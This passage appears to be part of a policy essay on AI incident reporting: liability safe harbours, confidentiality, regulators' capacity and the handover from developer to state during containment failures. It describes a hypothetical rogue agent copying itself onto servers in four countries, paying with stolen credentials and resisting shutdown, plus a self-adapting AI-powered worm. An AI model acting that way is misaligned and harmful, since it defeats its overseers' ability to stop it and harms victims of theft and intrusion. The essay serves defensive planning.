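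The obvious way to encourage reporting is to protect companies that report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. Participants that stayed silent would then lose money without anyone having to prove a violation.

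A broad safe harbour would go too far, because careless developers would pay for less of the harm they cause. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a company's other obligations. The law can keep that liability and still protect incident reports, as long as the protection does not cover the conduct they describe. A court could refuse to admit a report as evidence, for example, but a victim could still sue using their own logs and other records.

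In the earlier example, the company would disclose only if exposure was at least 91% likely. Suppose that protection for companies that report cut the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $2 million, while a company that kept quiet and was found out still paid the full $11 million. That threshold would fall to about 18%. If the state instead raised the penalty for concealment to $50 million, it would fall to 17%. Doing both would lower it to about 3%. In this example, protection and penalties work about equally well, and best together, but even both may not be enough when a company is almost certain it won't be found out.

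Confidentiality can provide some of the protection. US pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. Aviation regulators waive certain penalties for pilots who report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries. Its design questions include whether reports should go to a regulator or an agency without regulatory powers.

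The aviation model doesn't transfer perfectly, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but so few frontier developers that an anonymous report about a swarm of agents would do little to hide which developer filed it. Confidentiality would still keep the details from competitors and attackers, and it would work well for individual employees, but it must not delay warnings to victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive at a security company, estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

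### Whether governments can act on what they receive

A report is of little use if the office that receives it doesn't understand it, as happened with OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal. OpenAI should have chosen a better address than a public inbox, but Australia also had no obvious place to send such a warning.

The European AI Office is better prepared to act on incident reports. Fischer and Presta write that it judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation.

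US federal capacity is more doubtful. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to the government's testing centre before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore check very little. Recruiting will be difficult, since Hatheway estimates that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and private owners control nearly 80% of AI computing power.

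The number of reports should be manageable if officials sort them well. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, and each took three working days to assess, the work would occupy five or six people. If near misses were ten times as common and took just as long, assessing them would take more than 50. A short form and a quick first check would be enough for most near misses, leaving experts free to study the few that reveal something new.

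Officials also need the power to ask follow-up questions. California obtained OpenAI's figure of 80 incidents through an investigation, but says it could not get the details that would show which ones mattered.

### The handover from company to state

Gruetzemacher's boundary between Class 0 and Class 1 is the natural point for the state to take over. Beyond it, someone has to restrict cloud regions or networks that belong to other companies and serve other people, and a developer has no right to do that, however much it knows about the model.

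California's proposed power would cover cases in which a developer, as Saxena puts it, "cannot or will not" contain a system. The two cases need different powers. If a developer refuses to stop a model, an order to the developer may be enough. If it has tried and failed, another order achieves nothing. Officials then need authority over the cloud companies and network operators that keep the system running, some of which will be in other states or countries.

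Officials will have little time to resolve this if the step up from Class 0 is as large as Gruetzemacher expects. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services. Responders may have to revoke its credentials everywhere, which requires cooperation from every company that issued them.

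In the earlier invented case, copies of an agent are running on rented servers in four countries and paying with stolen credentials. The developer can identify the copies but can't switch them off. The cloud companies can, but they fear lawsuits from customers who lose service. Each government can protect or compel the companies on its own territory, and if one of the four hesitates, the agent keeps a refuge. Before such an incident begins, the parties have to agree on several things:

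- **The trigger.** A developer should call the government when it can't account for every copy of a model within a fixed time, or when an agent obtains computing power outside the company's control. Waiting for proof of a Class 1 incident would waste the period in which Class 0 measures might still work.
- **The people.** Each side needs a duty officer who answers at any hour and understands the technical report. Deputies need authority to act if their superiors can't be reached.
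- **The evidence.** Weak evidence should be enough to freeze some accounts for an hour, while closing a cloud region requires much more. If nobody has set these standards, lawyers will argue about them during the emergency.
- **The legal powers.** Cloud companies need to know whose orders they must follow, and who compensates customers after a mistaken shutdown.
- **The division of work.** The state should decide on restrictions outside the company, but the developer has to keep supplying logs, engineers and a list of running copies.
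- **Other countries.** Governments need a common procedure for acting simultaneously. Gruetzemacher suggests that they negotiate shutdown protocols in advance, and admits that his framework says little about how.
- **The end.** Someone has to verify that the threat is gone before services return. The developer's view is essential here, but it shouldn't be decisive, since the company will want to resume work.

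Preparation also affects whether leaders will use their powers. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if they know that food, medicine and electricity supplies can withstand it. A government that has never checked which hospitals depend on a cloud region will probably hesitate to close it, which gives the agent more time. A joint exercise would expose such gaps at little expense. It could also show whether the developer has a complete list of a model's running copies, since no state order can make up for missing entries.

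The handover depends on a developer noticing the problem and calling. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points to a case in which no developer would call. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The original developer of such a model can't see the worm or switch it off. The first report would come from a victim or a network operator, so the state's emergency number has to be open to them as well.
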